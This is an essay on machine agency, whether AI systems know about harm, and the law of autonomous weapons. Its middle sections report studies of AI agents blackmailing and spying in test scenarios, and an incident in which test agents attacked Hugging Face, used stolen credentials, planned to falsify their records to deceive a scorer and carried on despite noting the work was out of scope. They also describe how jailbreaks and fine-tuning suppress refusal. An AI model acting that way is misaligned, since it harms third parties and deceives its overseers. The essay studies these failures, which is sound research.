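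Winfield's robot also searches forward, but with a model that its programmers supplied. In the 2022 paper, Butlin says that planning with a supplied model is not enough for agency, because it involves no learning. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) would apparently include the robot, since it defines agency as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung rates systems on several scales instead of giving a single verdict. The scales include goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A robot that looks 10 seconds ahead might do fairly well on goal-directedness and very badly on long-term planning.

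Someone could record what a reinforcement learner does in every state and train a second network to copy it. The copy would behave identically, but Butlin's emphasis on history leads him to accept the odd consequence that it wouldn't be an agent, because its own training was never sensitive to what its actions led to. This distinction is of little use to an inspector who only wants to predict what a machine will do next, but it should matter to one who wants to know why the machine behaves as it does, because another machine's training explains the copy's behavior.

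Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, try to build the reasons in. Their example is a robot that carries packages across a narrow bridge. If it steps onto a square where someone is standing, it pushes them into the water, and anyone in the water eventually drowns unless it pulls them out. The robot has two rules:

- If a person is on the bridge, wait.
- If a person is drowning, rescue them.

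When the robot can't do both, the second rule takes priority. A "moral shield" then blocks every movement that doesn't fit the resulting obligation, and the robot uses ordinary reinforcement learning to choose among the rest. A person acting as a "moral judge" can correct the robot by telling it what it should have done and why, and the robot adds that reason to its rules.

This makes it fairly easy to tell which reason the robot acted on. If somebody is drowning while another person blocks the bridge, removing the drowning person from the robot's list of facts makes it wait. Removing the person on the bridge doesn't change its obligation to attempt the rescue, because the rescue rule had already overridden the reason to wait. But the rule about waiting contains no forecast that the person on the bridge would fall in, so the robot could act on a good reason without representing the harm that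 makes it good. Winfield's robot, by contrast, forecasts the harm but has no stated reason to avoid it.

Baum and colleagues also distinguish between internal and external justification. An action is internally justified if the reasons the robot has support it, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist support it. Their architecture can guarantee only internal justification, and a robot with bad rules would be internally justified in doing terrible things. They left the evaluation of the design for later work.

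### Killing for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that an autonomous weapon would be morally deficient even if it made exactly the same decisions as a good soldier. They compared it to a soldier in a just war who kills only people he is permitted to kill, but who enlisted because he hates their race. Something seems wrong with sending him. They argued that killing is so serious that it should be done for the right reasons. To act for a reason, an agent needs beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to take some fact as counting in favour of what it does. They hold that machines have neither, so they can't kill for the right reasons.

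One reply is that weapons don't need to act for reasons. An artillery shell has none, and that doesn't make it wrong to use, because the people who fired it had reasons. On this view the hateful soldier is a bad comparison, since he acts for a bad reason and the weapon acts for none. Purves and his colleagues can answer that the gunners chose what to hit, while an officer who launches an autonomous weapon leaves part of that choice to the machine. The officer may have an excellent reason to attack tanks in a valley but no reason to attack the particular vehicle the weapon picks. The reply is therefore convincing for a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, where the officer's reason covers every likely target, but much less convincing for a drone searching a city.

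Another reply is that outcomes matter more than motives to the people spared. If soldiers with good motives would kill 20 civilians by mistake in a campaign and machines with no motives would kill 10, the 10 people spared would have little reason to object to how the machines decide. Purves and his colleagues can accept this, because they claim only that the machine's decisions are deficient in one respect, and saving 10 lives could easily outweigh that. But these numbers are invented, and the reply is persuasive only if real machines kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

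Reasons matter to that question too. The hateful soldier is worrying partly because of what he will do when nobody is watching, just as the shopkeeper's motive matters when a stranger comes in. If a weapon spares civilians because of a feature that happened to accompany them in its trials, it may stop sparing them when that feature is missing. The intervention test can reveal this whether or not the weapon literally has reasons, so the test is useful even to people who reject the 2015 argument.

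Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, disputes the premise that machines can't respond to reasons. He thinks this premise depends on an outdated picture of AI as programs that follow fixed rules. A system that learns to play chess well becomes sensitive to material advantage and the safety of the king, and these guide its moves. Similarly, a weapon could learn from battlefield recordings and simulations in which people had scored the possible actions as more or less morally correct. Cogley adds that people often don't spell out reasons for their moral judgements either. They recoil at the thought of someone abusing a puppy without first working out that it is wrong.

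This is a good answer to the claim that machines only follow rules, but it doesn't show that they act for the right reasons. A chess program is sensitive to the king's safety because that helps it win. A weapon trained on scores people gave would be sensitive to whatever predicted those scores, which might be civilians' lives or bright clothing. By contrast, a person who recoils at cruelty to a puppy can usually say afterwards that the puppy was suffering, and would stop recoiling on learning that it was a toy.

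A machine that acts for reasons can still act badly. Cogley discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow suggests that it might have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wanted to frighten the soldiers watching. In Cogley's version, either the weapon failed to perceive that all of them were surrendering, or it attacked on purpose because it knew that other enemy troops had recently faked a surrender. An investigator with the weapon's recorded state could replay the decision with the earlier trick deleted from its memory. If the weapon then did not attack, the trick was its reason. If it still attacked, the investigator could enter the surrender as a recognised fact and replay the decision again.

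## Judging what language-model agents know about harm

An investigator has to replay an autonomous weapon's recorded state to find out why it attacked. A language-model agent often also writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before it acts, so the investigator can read that text, which may describe who would get hurt and how. Winfield's robot had a danger score of 10 for a fall into the hole, but it couldn't have described the broken bones a person can get from falling.

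An agent's ability to describe a harm is further evidence that it knows about the harm. In McCarthy's comparison with cryptograms, a language model is a much longer cryptogram than a robot with one hazard to avoid, because anybody can ask it hundreds of questions about the same fall, such as whether a mattress at the bottom would help. If its answers are consistent, it is hard to argue that the model represents only a shape entering a marked area. The model can also describe harms that nobody listed for it, including slow ones, such as what the wrong tablets might do to a patient by evening.

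However, the harm an agent states may not influence what it does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine a language model that interviews job candidates and justifies its recommendations. It might give respectable reasons while relying on race or gender. They cite work by Zhou and Joachims showing how easy it is to justify a model's decisions in ways that don't match how the model works. An agent that writes "nobody uses this database" before deleting it could also be giving a reason that played no part in its decision.

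### What makes an internal state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what a person believes don't work on it. You can test whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow by letting them choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, but a model can't receive the dollar. They also thought that models did too little for anyone to infer beliefs from their behaviour. That was fair in 2024 but is less so now that agents carry out long tasks and leave long records. Their other reason for looking inside the model still holds, because researchers can read and change every number in it and nobody can do the equivalent with a brain.

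A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which adjusts it, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens. The final list for the last token determines how probable each possible next token is. Researchers call the intermediate lists hidden states. They use a separate program, called a probe, to infer what the model believes from a hidden state, without giving the probe the text that produced it. This is like inferring from a brain scan whether somebody thinks a claim is true.

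A probe always produces an answer, so the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether it has found anything like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four are matters of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any state in any model meets them.

Accuracy means that the state should distinguish truths from falsehoods on questions where the model ought to know the answer. A probe can pass this test without detecting truth. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself. A probe for harm could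 fail in the same way by detecting violent words.

Coherence requires the state to follow the meaning of a sentence, not its wording. If a model believes the cup is to the right of the dog, it should equally believe the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts, since even someone who has never counted the stars knows that their number is either odd or even. But many properties other than truth are also coherent, such as being what most Westerners believe. For harm, a state that tracks "most people would disapprove of this" could pass the test nearly as well as one that tracks "this would injure someone".

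Uniformity requires a probe to work across different subjects, so one trained on burns must also work for poisoning. There is some evidence against uniformity even for plain facts. Marks and Tegmark found cases where the pattern that marked true statements about cities differed between positive and negated sentences.

The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the state when producing its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to somebody going out in the rain, but recommends a newspaper after a researcher shifts its internal representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsity. That would be evidence that the model had been using the belief. But as with Vanderelst and Winfield's helpful and aggressive robots, a positive result wouldn't show what the model's goal is.

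### Recognising a harmful request and refusing it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) read and altered the hidden states of three chat models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Earlier researchers had found a "refusal direction", a pattern in the hidden states that makes a model refuse, and often assumed that it also represented harmfulness. If so, recognizing a request as harmful and refusing it would be the same state inside the model.

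The researchers recorded hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the markers that chat software adds after the request to show that it is the model's turn. When they left out the markers, the models refused fewer harmful requests, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms largely at the markers.

At each point, they averaged the hidden states for harmful requests that the model had refused and for harmless ones that it had accepted. They scored any new hidden state h by comparing it with the two averages:

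score = cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the harmful average is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 3), a request at (2, 1) scores 0.99 − 0.71 = 0.28, so it counts as harmful, while a request at (1, 2) scores −0.28 and counts as harmless.

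The informative cases are those where a model mistakenly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. For example, Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy. At the end of the request, these cases mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of how the model then responded, but after the markers they grouped by whether the model refused.

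Zhao and colleagues then used the first score, averaged over the layers, as a detector of harmful requests:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, with markers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Harmful requests refused, without markers | 85.3% | 58.9% | 81.3% |
| Accepted harmful requests that the detector classed as harmful | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Refused harmless requests that the detector classed as harmless | 100% | 78.5% | 91.6% |

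The detector classed Llama 2's state as harmful nearly every time the model accepted a harmful request. The result is much weaker for the other two models. For almost half of the harmful requests that Qwen2 accepted, the detector found no recognition of harm. Qwen2 may have complied because it hadn't registered the harm, or the detector may have missed that recognition, since its cut-off at zero was only a default.

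The score measures what a hidden state resembles, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, the researchers subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one and added the difference, the harmfulness direction, to the hidden states while the model read a new request. In the two-number example, the difference is (2, −2), and adding it to the harmless request at (1, 2) gives (3, 0), whose score is 0.63. This steering made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and steering along the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

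Because both directions can cause refusals, this experiment can't fully separate them. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so that recognising harm would lead to a word that sounds like agreement. Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction began to change the answers from "No" to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal direction generally left the answers at "No". With harmful requests, reversing the harmfulness direction produced "No", but reversing the refusal direction didn't.

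This is good evidence that the two states are different, although the comparison wasn't perfectly matched. The harmfulness direction was added only to the tokens before the question, while the refusal direction was added to all the tokens because it had almost no effect when added to the request alone. The wording of the question also varied between models because some models ignored it and answered the original request.

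The evidence that the first state is a general belief about harm is weaker. In Qwen2, the harmfulness directions varied more across kinds of harm than the refusal directions did. Reversing the direction for hate, harassment and violence made the model answer "No" to every request of that kind, but reversing the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of campaigning requests. The detector also did badly on unfamiliar material. On one set of real chat messages, the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions caught only about a third of the unsafe ones. On another set, the Qwen2 version caught 20% to 51%, depending on the kind of harm. After the researchers added a few examples from the same source, it caught 83% to 95%.

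By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, the state does fairly well on accuracy for familiar kinds of input, poorly on uniformity, and best on use when the model has to say whether something is harmful. Its effect on what the model then does varies a lot between models. Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof. They studied three models, each with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and warn that the findings may not hold for larger ones.

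### Why Wallach and Allen need both demands

In these models, being cognisant of harm and acting on that knowledge can fail independently. A model that refuses to explain an options trade, even though its hidden state represents the request as harmless, resembles the robot that brakes only to protect its bumper. If a model helps someone steal a car while its hidden state represents the request as harmful, it is cognisant of the harm, at least in a thin sense, but doesn't act accordingly.

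Jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to make a model accept what it would normally refuse, can disrupt either its recognition of harm or its refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that meaningless added text and elaborate role-playing instructions generally suppressed the refusal signal, while in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high. Persuasive arguments sometimes made the model's internal state represent the harmful request as harmless. Repairing the first kind of failure would require strengthening the link between recognition and refusal, but that would not repair the second, because the model no longer recognizes the harm.

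Training can also break the link between judging a request harmful and refusing it. The researchers trained models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. The effect was much like that of changing one line of code in Vanderelst and Winfield's robot.

All these experiments tested users' requests, but an agent mostly needs to judge its own actions. "Delete the old folder" is a harmless request unless the folder holds the only copy of a hospital's records, a fact the agent may have learned from a file it opened twenty steps earlier. A detector of harmful requests could miss this. A better experiment would record the agent's hidden state just before each action and compare it with what the action did to people in a simulation. It would then need to change only the predicted injury,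 as in the intervention test, and see whether the agent chose differently.

### Agents that saw the problem and went ahead

In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a set of experiments that gave models considerable autonomy in scenarios with obstacles to their goals. According to the version of its report in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider tested were at least sometimes willing to do serious harm. They blackmailed people, engaged in corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, took actions that could have led to someone's death. The report attributed this to deliberate strategy, not confusion. Anthropic wasn't aware at the time of any such behaviour by models in real use.

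McDermott would have wanted to rename a word like "deliberate". It implies that the model weighed the harm and accepted it, which the blackmail doesn't establish. The people in these scenarios were also invented, so a model that realised this would have been right to conclude that nobody would suffer.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in an attack that affected real people. The target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined around 1,300 records of what the agents had done and written. About 95% of the agents ran on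 an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents often wrote that no one had intended what they were doing. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's systems. The investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task. Some agents also asked whether it was ethical, but such doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

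A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another had a key that let it restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. It did neither because of the ethical risk, though it went on using stolen credentials. A third could have used somebody's email account to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It wrote that emailing a "real researcher" might amount to social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and it asked the other agents for consent. One of them vetoed the plan on ethical grounds, and the agent apparently dropped it.

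METR searched all the records and found only between three and six agents that had considered telling a human, and none that tried. One seems to have thought that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user."

Most of this is evidence that the agents recognised a broken rule, which is different from foreseeing harm. An agent can know that it has no permission to enter a server without representing anyone who would suffer. The agent that wouldn't delete the running machines comes closest to what Wallach and Allen asked for, because it distinguished a more damaging action from a less damaging one and chose the latter. The others don't seem to have wanted to hurt Hugging Face. When the investigators had 100 agents' reasons for joining classified, 97 had shown an interest in how the test was scored. These agents were more like the competitive version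 of Vanderelst and Winfield's robot, which ignored what happened to its owner, than the aggressive version, which worked against her.

The investigators caution that they looked for recognition that the attack was unintended in samples of only 10 to 30 records. Their "often" therefore can't be turned into a percentage. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing. METR worries that the resulting anecdotes may be too charitable to the agents under investigation.

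### Other explanations for what the agents wrote

An agent that writes "this is unethical" and carries on may know that it is doing wrong, or it may be playing a part. A model trained on many thrillers could treat a blackmail scenario as a scene and write what a schemer would think. In Chalmers's terms, it would then be supposing that someone gets hurt without believing it. Some of the Hugging Face agents' vocabulary fits this, such as their use of "permadeath", a term from video games, for the irreversible loss of an agent's chance at its task. A researcher could test for role-play by offering the same choice twice, once with the dramatic details and once as a dull office procedure with the same victims. If the model does harm only in the dramatic version, role-play is a good explanation. The victims would still be harmed, though, if the agent's actions had real effects.

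A simpler possibility is that the model is imitating its training text. People writing about a dubious plan often stop to ask whether it is right, so a model trained on their writing may produce the question at that point without having predicted anything. One way to test this is to vary alarming wording and actual danger separately, as the "strangle" example does on a small scale. The hidden states of all three models mostly represented such requests as harmless even when the models refused them, which suggests that they capture more than the wording. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers' harmless examples included other requests from the same collection of misleading phrases.

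A test for an agent should depend on a fact that the agent must combine with its plan to predict the harm. Suppose an agent controls a valve in a factory, and a manual it read earlier describes the room on the other side as either an empty store or an occupied workshop, with the rest of the text unchanged. An agent that merely imitates people's worries should voice them about equally often in both versions, while one that predicts the harm should stop when the room is an occupied workshop.

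The agents could also have realised that they were in a test. The ones that attacked Hugging Face certainly had, since they spent days trying to work out how it was scored. But they may still have thought that people outside the test would be affected. One described what it had found as a "massive real HF security breach artifact", and the agent with the email account wrote of a real researcher. Experimenters should therefore separately vary whether the agent seems to be under evaluation and whether the people it could harm seem real. An agent that behaves better only when it seems to be under evaluation is probably trying to improve its score, whereas one that behaves better only when the people seem real is responding to the harm. The people would have to be simulated in every version, and a capable model may detect that.

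The written reasoning may still not be the reasoning that produced the action. Many of the Hugging Face agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions to deceive the scorer, but they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning text. An agent also has little reason to invent an admission that it is breaking the rules. So the admissions are probably better evidence of what the agents represented than a polished justification would be, but they could still have had no effect on the agents' decisions.

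Changing the text is the most direct way to check whether a sentence about ethics affected an agent's decision. A researcher can take the record up to the moment of decision, delete the sentence and let the model continue from there many times. If it goes ahead equally often with and without the sentence, the sentence made no difference. The harm might still be represented in the hidden states, because the rest of the record implies it. The researcher should then steer those states towards and away from harmfulness, and also add a random direction of the same size to see whether any disturbance would have changed the choice. The researcher should also test the agent's excuses. If it wrote that it would continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, the researcher can give it a possible task, or remove the peers, and see whether it stops.

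Outside researchers can't do this with the model behind most of the attack. METR could not query it, and OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it even to its own researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol is still running, and 122 of the records came from it. OpenAI could replay those records with access to the model's hidden states, which the investigators didn't have.

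## What the law of war requires to be foreseen, and by whom

METR's investigators asked what OpenAI's agents recognised before attacking Hugging Face. After an attack in war, an investigator has to ask what people expected, because bombing a house can be lawful or criminal depending on the harm the attackers could foresee. Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the protection of civilians under the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel never joined it, but both accept that they must distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm.

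### Four duties to look ahead

| Rule | What someone must foresee | When |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) | Whether the target is military, and whether the attacker can limit the weapon's effects | Before each attack |
| Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) | The harm to civilians and the military advantage | When deciding to attack |
| Precautions (Article 57) | Which weapon, method and target would do least harm | From planning until the attack is over |
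| Weapons review (Article 36) | Whether some or all uses of a new weapon would be illegal | While a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts it |

The rule of distinction applies to weapons as well as targets. Attackers may target only fighters and military objectives, and they must treat a person as a civilian if in doubt. They also may not use a weapon whose effects they can't limit as the Protocol requires. Sharkey gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, which circles until it detects a radar that isn't friendly, then dives into it. Like most anti-radiation missiles, it can't distinguish a military radar from one on the roof of a school. An officer who launches one over a town therefore has to know beforehand where the civilian radars are.

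The proportionality rule compares two forecasts. The Protocol forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attack may therefore have been lawful even if it killed 40 civilians whom nobody could have expected to be there, whereas an attack expected to kill 40 civilians for a trivial gain was unlawful even if the bomb failed to explode.

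Article 57 gives its main duties to people who "plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain if the harm would be excessive. The article also requires somebody to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive, but it doesn't specify to whom this must become apparent. That hardly matters for an artillery shell, which nobody can call back, but it matters for a weapon that searches for an hour, because the only sensor near the target may be the weapon's own.

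The state is responsible for reviewing a weapon, long before any commander is involved. Reviewers consider the normal use they anticipate at the time of the review. That is fairly easy to anticipate for a rifle, but for an autonomous weapon it could include any town the weapon might fly over.

Courts judge expectations by the standard of a reasonable commander, without hindsight. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. In 1948, a tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. He was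 wrong, but the judges considered the situation as it had appeared to him.

Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker launched it knowing that the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive". A commander who should have expected the harm, but didn't, may have broken the Protocol without committing that crime.

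The Protocol doesn't define how likely a harm must be before someone "expects" it. Suppose every hospital in the detector's district holds 200 people. A flagged building has a 16% chance of being a hospital, so the average toll from attacking it is about 32 people. A commander who takes "expected" to mean "more likely than not" would expect no hospital deaths. The average is the better reading, because the other would let a commander ignore every risk below 50%. Under either reading, the duties to verify the target and to resolve doubt in favour of civilians should stop this attack.

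### Easy and hard proportionality

Sharkey separates two problems that people confuse when they claim robots could calculate proportionality better than soldiers. The easy problem is minimizing collateral damage by choosing the right munition and directing it well. The hard problem is deciding whether to use force at all, given what the attack is likely to achieve.

His example is a target near a school with 200 children. Software might find a bomb that would kill 50 of them instead of all 200. That solves the easy problem, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should drop the bomb. In the Protocol's terms, the software has helped choose a weapon under Article 57 but has not made the comparison in Article 51.

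Sharkey calls the hard problem "a human qualitative and subjective decision", which accountable commanders must make from experience and awareness of the situation. But part of the problem is forecasting. Sharkey himself asks whether a strike would set back the military's aims by angering local people, and a machine might conceivably help to answer that. Even with perfect forecasts, someone would still have to decide how many children's lives a headquarters is worth. The law gives no formula for that comparison, and a machine can't find one by collecting more data.

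Estimating civilian casualties is difficult too, because the software needs to know, for example, how many children are in a school. The US military's method, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in 2009, has five levels. Planners first check whether there are civilian buildings within the weapon's hazard radius. If there are, they consider other weapons, fuses and angles of attack. If civilians would still be in danger, planners estimate casualties from the size of the building, the number of people usually in that kind of building at that time of day, and the share of them the weapon would hit. In a hypothetical example, a building of 2,000 square metres with 2 people per 100 square metres would hold 40 people, and if the weapon hit a quarter of them, the estimate would be 10 casualties. The method leaves out passers-by whose presence planners can't predict.

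If the estimate of civilian deaths exceeds a set number, a more senior person has to approve the strike. The limit determines who must decide whether the expected deaths are acceptable, but it doesn't answer that question. The *New York Times* reported that in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians needed the defence secretary's approval. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all.

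Software has long done some of this work. Sharkey mentions a US program called "bugsplat", which helps planners choose a munition. In 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli officers had used a program to estimate how many people were in a house in Gaza. The program started with the number who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of residents who seemed to have left the neighbourhood. If half had gone, a house of ten counted as five, although all ten might have been at home. The Israeli military said it assesses the expected harm individually for each target.

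An estimate of that kind has the same fault as the weapon that clears every building because hospitals are rare. It may be right on average, but it doesn't depend on who is in the particular house. An officer who relies on it has an expectation in the sense that there is a number on the screen, but it isn't clear that the officer has made reasonable use of the information available.

### Whose expectation counts

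In these examples, a person sees the estimate and then decides. But the person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). According to SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, the legal worry about software that advises people is that they will rely on it too much, while the worry about autonomous weapons is whether their users can reasonably foresee and control the effects.

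Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a town for two hours and attack any rocket launcher it finds. After 90 minutes, it finds one beside a school, just as lessons end. The drone predicts that no civilians will be hurt, fires, and kills 20 children.

Nobody expected zero deaths, since the commander never saw the drone's prediction and had no chance to doubt it. One could still treat that prediction as the commander's expectation, because the drone was closer to the scene and had newer information. On this view, the attack was lawful if zero was a reasonable estimate from what the camera showed. But if the drone had predicted 20 deaths and fired anyway because of a fault, the same view would attribute that prediction to the commander too. It would be unjust to convict him on the basis of a log that he couldn't have read.

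The alternative is to treat the drone as a means of attack and its prediction as a part of it, like the fuse of a bomb. The commander then has to foresee how the drone generally behaves, but not each shot. He needs to know how often its forecasts leave out people, that it may search near schools, and when lessons end. If he couldn't foresee these things well enough, he should have shortened the search or kept the drone away from the town.

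This second reading fits the law better. Diplomats drafting rules on autonomous weapons provisionally agreed in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The second reading also gives armies a reason to test their weapons. Under the first reading, attacks near schools could look lawful because a poor sensor never detected children.

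Its weakness is that proportionality depends on the details of each attack. A commander who knows that a drone harms civilians in 1% of its attacks still can't tell whether the next attack will be excessive, because the harm and the advantage both depend on the target. General knowledge is enough only if the possible targets are similar, as they are for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. In the town, one launcher may be about to fire on a city, while another is broken and stands next to a school.

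The drone's forecast can matter legally if it reaches somebody. Under the Galić test, people must make reasonable use of the information available to them. If the drone transmits its forecasts and the commander has a working link, he can hardly ignore a warning about children. His knowledge of the forecast would then count legally, rather than the machine's knowledge of the children. Without the link, the duty to cancel an attack when its unlawfulness "becomes apparent" may never apply to him, which is a good reason to hold that he should have planned for losing the link.

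### A court that looked to the programmer

A Singapore court had to decide what a party "knew" when only its program had acted. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software written by one of its directors, Maxwell Boonen. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off its supply of outside prices. B2C2's program then sold ether at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Boonen had programmed that price in case the market had too few orders for the software to calculate a sensible one. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

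In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake. Singapore's common law allows a contract to be undone for that reason only if the other side knew about the mistake, but no person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority of the Court of Appeal looked to the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. Quoine's defence failed because Boonen hadn't written the program believing that buyers would only ever accept a price like the one in these trades by mistake, or intending to exploit such a mistake.

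Applied to a weapon, this approach would make the programmer's foresight matter. If the programmers knew that their detector missed clinics in converted schools, a court could count that knowledge even if the weapon's operators didn't have it. However, programmers may finish their work years before an attack, without knowing the town or the military advantage, in which case they can't have made the comparison that proportionality requires. A court also can't convict either person by combining the programmer's knowledge with the commander's decision to launch. And *Quoine* was about whether a contract was binding, so nobody's liberty was at stake.

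The majority also relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning it always did the same thing in the same circumstances, as its programmer had instructed. A trained neural network can be deterministic too, but nobody wrote its rules for recognising a hospital, and its developers may have had no state of mind about converted schools.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have realised on learning of the trades. He thought the price was obviously an error. His test is closer than the majority's to the reasonable commander standard, because it starts from the facts of the event instead of the programmer's plans. Applying it to the drone would mean asking what a competent officer would have concluded from the same pictures. The answer would help establish whether the drone's attack was unreasonable, but not who was at fault for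 launching a drone that could make such an attack.

### Whether anyone is left to hold responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that there may be nobody to hold responsible for deaths caused by a weapon that really makes its own choices, such as the one in his story that bombs surrendering soldiers. In his view, the programmers aren't to blame if they warned the army about the weapon's limits, since a system that learns will do things they couldn't predict. The officer who launched it didn't choose its target and couldn't control the choice. The machine can't be responsible either, because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical.

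One reply to Sparrow is that the officer is responsible for the launch. If a zookeeper lets a tiger into a playground, we don't excuse him because he couldn't predict which child it would attack. Opening the cage was wrong because he couldn't predict what the tiger would do. Likewise, an officer who can't foresee what a weapon will do has a duty not to launch it where civilians live. This answers most of Sparrow's argument, but it doesn't cover the case where a careful officer launches a well-tested weapon and it does something nobody had reason to expect. When an ordinary shell goes astray, people call the deaths it causes accidents.

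Autonomous weapons differ because the same fault can recur across a fleet. In the earlier example of 20,000 attacks on cleared buildings, each officer who orders one attack can truthfully call a hit on a hospital an unlikely accident. But the general who authorises them all should expect about ten hits. The chance of at least one is over 99.99%, so the general knows almost for certain that a hospital will be hit, though not which one. Whoever approved the fleet should therefore bear most of the responsibility for that risk. It is less clear whether a criminal court would agree, because war crimes law usually deals with particular attacks.

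Sharkey describes a more ordinary problem, which is that too many people could be held responsible. The commander, the mission's programmer, the manufacturer and the officials who adopted the weapon can all blame one another, or claim that someone tampered with it. The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman respond that trials are only one way to enforce the law of war, and that insisting on them could block machines that would save civilians. Sharkey answers that without accountability, many more civilians could be in danger. Who is right depends partly on whether such machines would save civilians, and neither side offers evidence that they would. A state can owe compensation for its forces' violations even if no one proves a particular officer's guilt, but compensation doesn't punish or deter that officer.

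Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, thinks the apparent gap in responsibility is largely an illusion. He distinguishes acting autonomously, which means operating without oversight, from having autonomy, which includes the ability to reflect on one's instructions and reject them. Weapons that only act autonomously are carrying out people's instructions, however many layers of machine learning lie in between. Because these weapons seem to make their own decisions, their operators seem shielded from responsibility. Stuart and Kneer cite research in which people who blamed an AI system more blamed its owners, users and designers less, which suggests that this shielding is a realistic worry.

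Yet Bellaby also writes that these people would have to accept blame for actions they couldn't directly control or reasonably expect to predict. Sparrow raises a similar problem, but Bellaby leaves the blame with the humans and concludes that it is wrong to put them in that position. He also rejects weapons of the second kind, because a weapon that could disagree with its orders would be too unpredictable to use. His dilemma is less convincing for weapons with a narrow task, such as a ship's anti-missile gun, because the crew can reasonably predict what the gun will do even though they don't choose each target.

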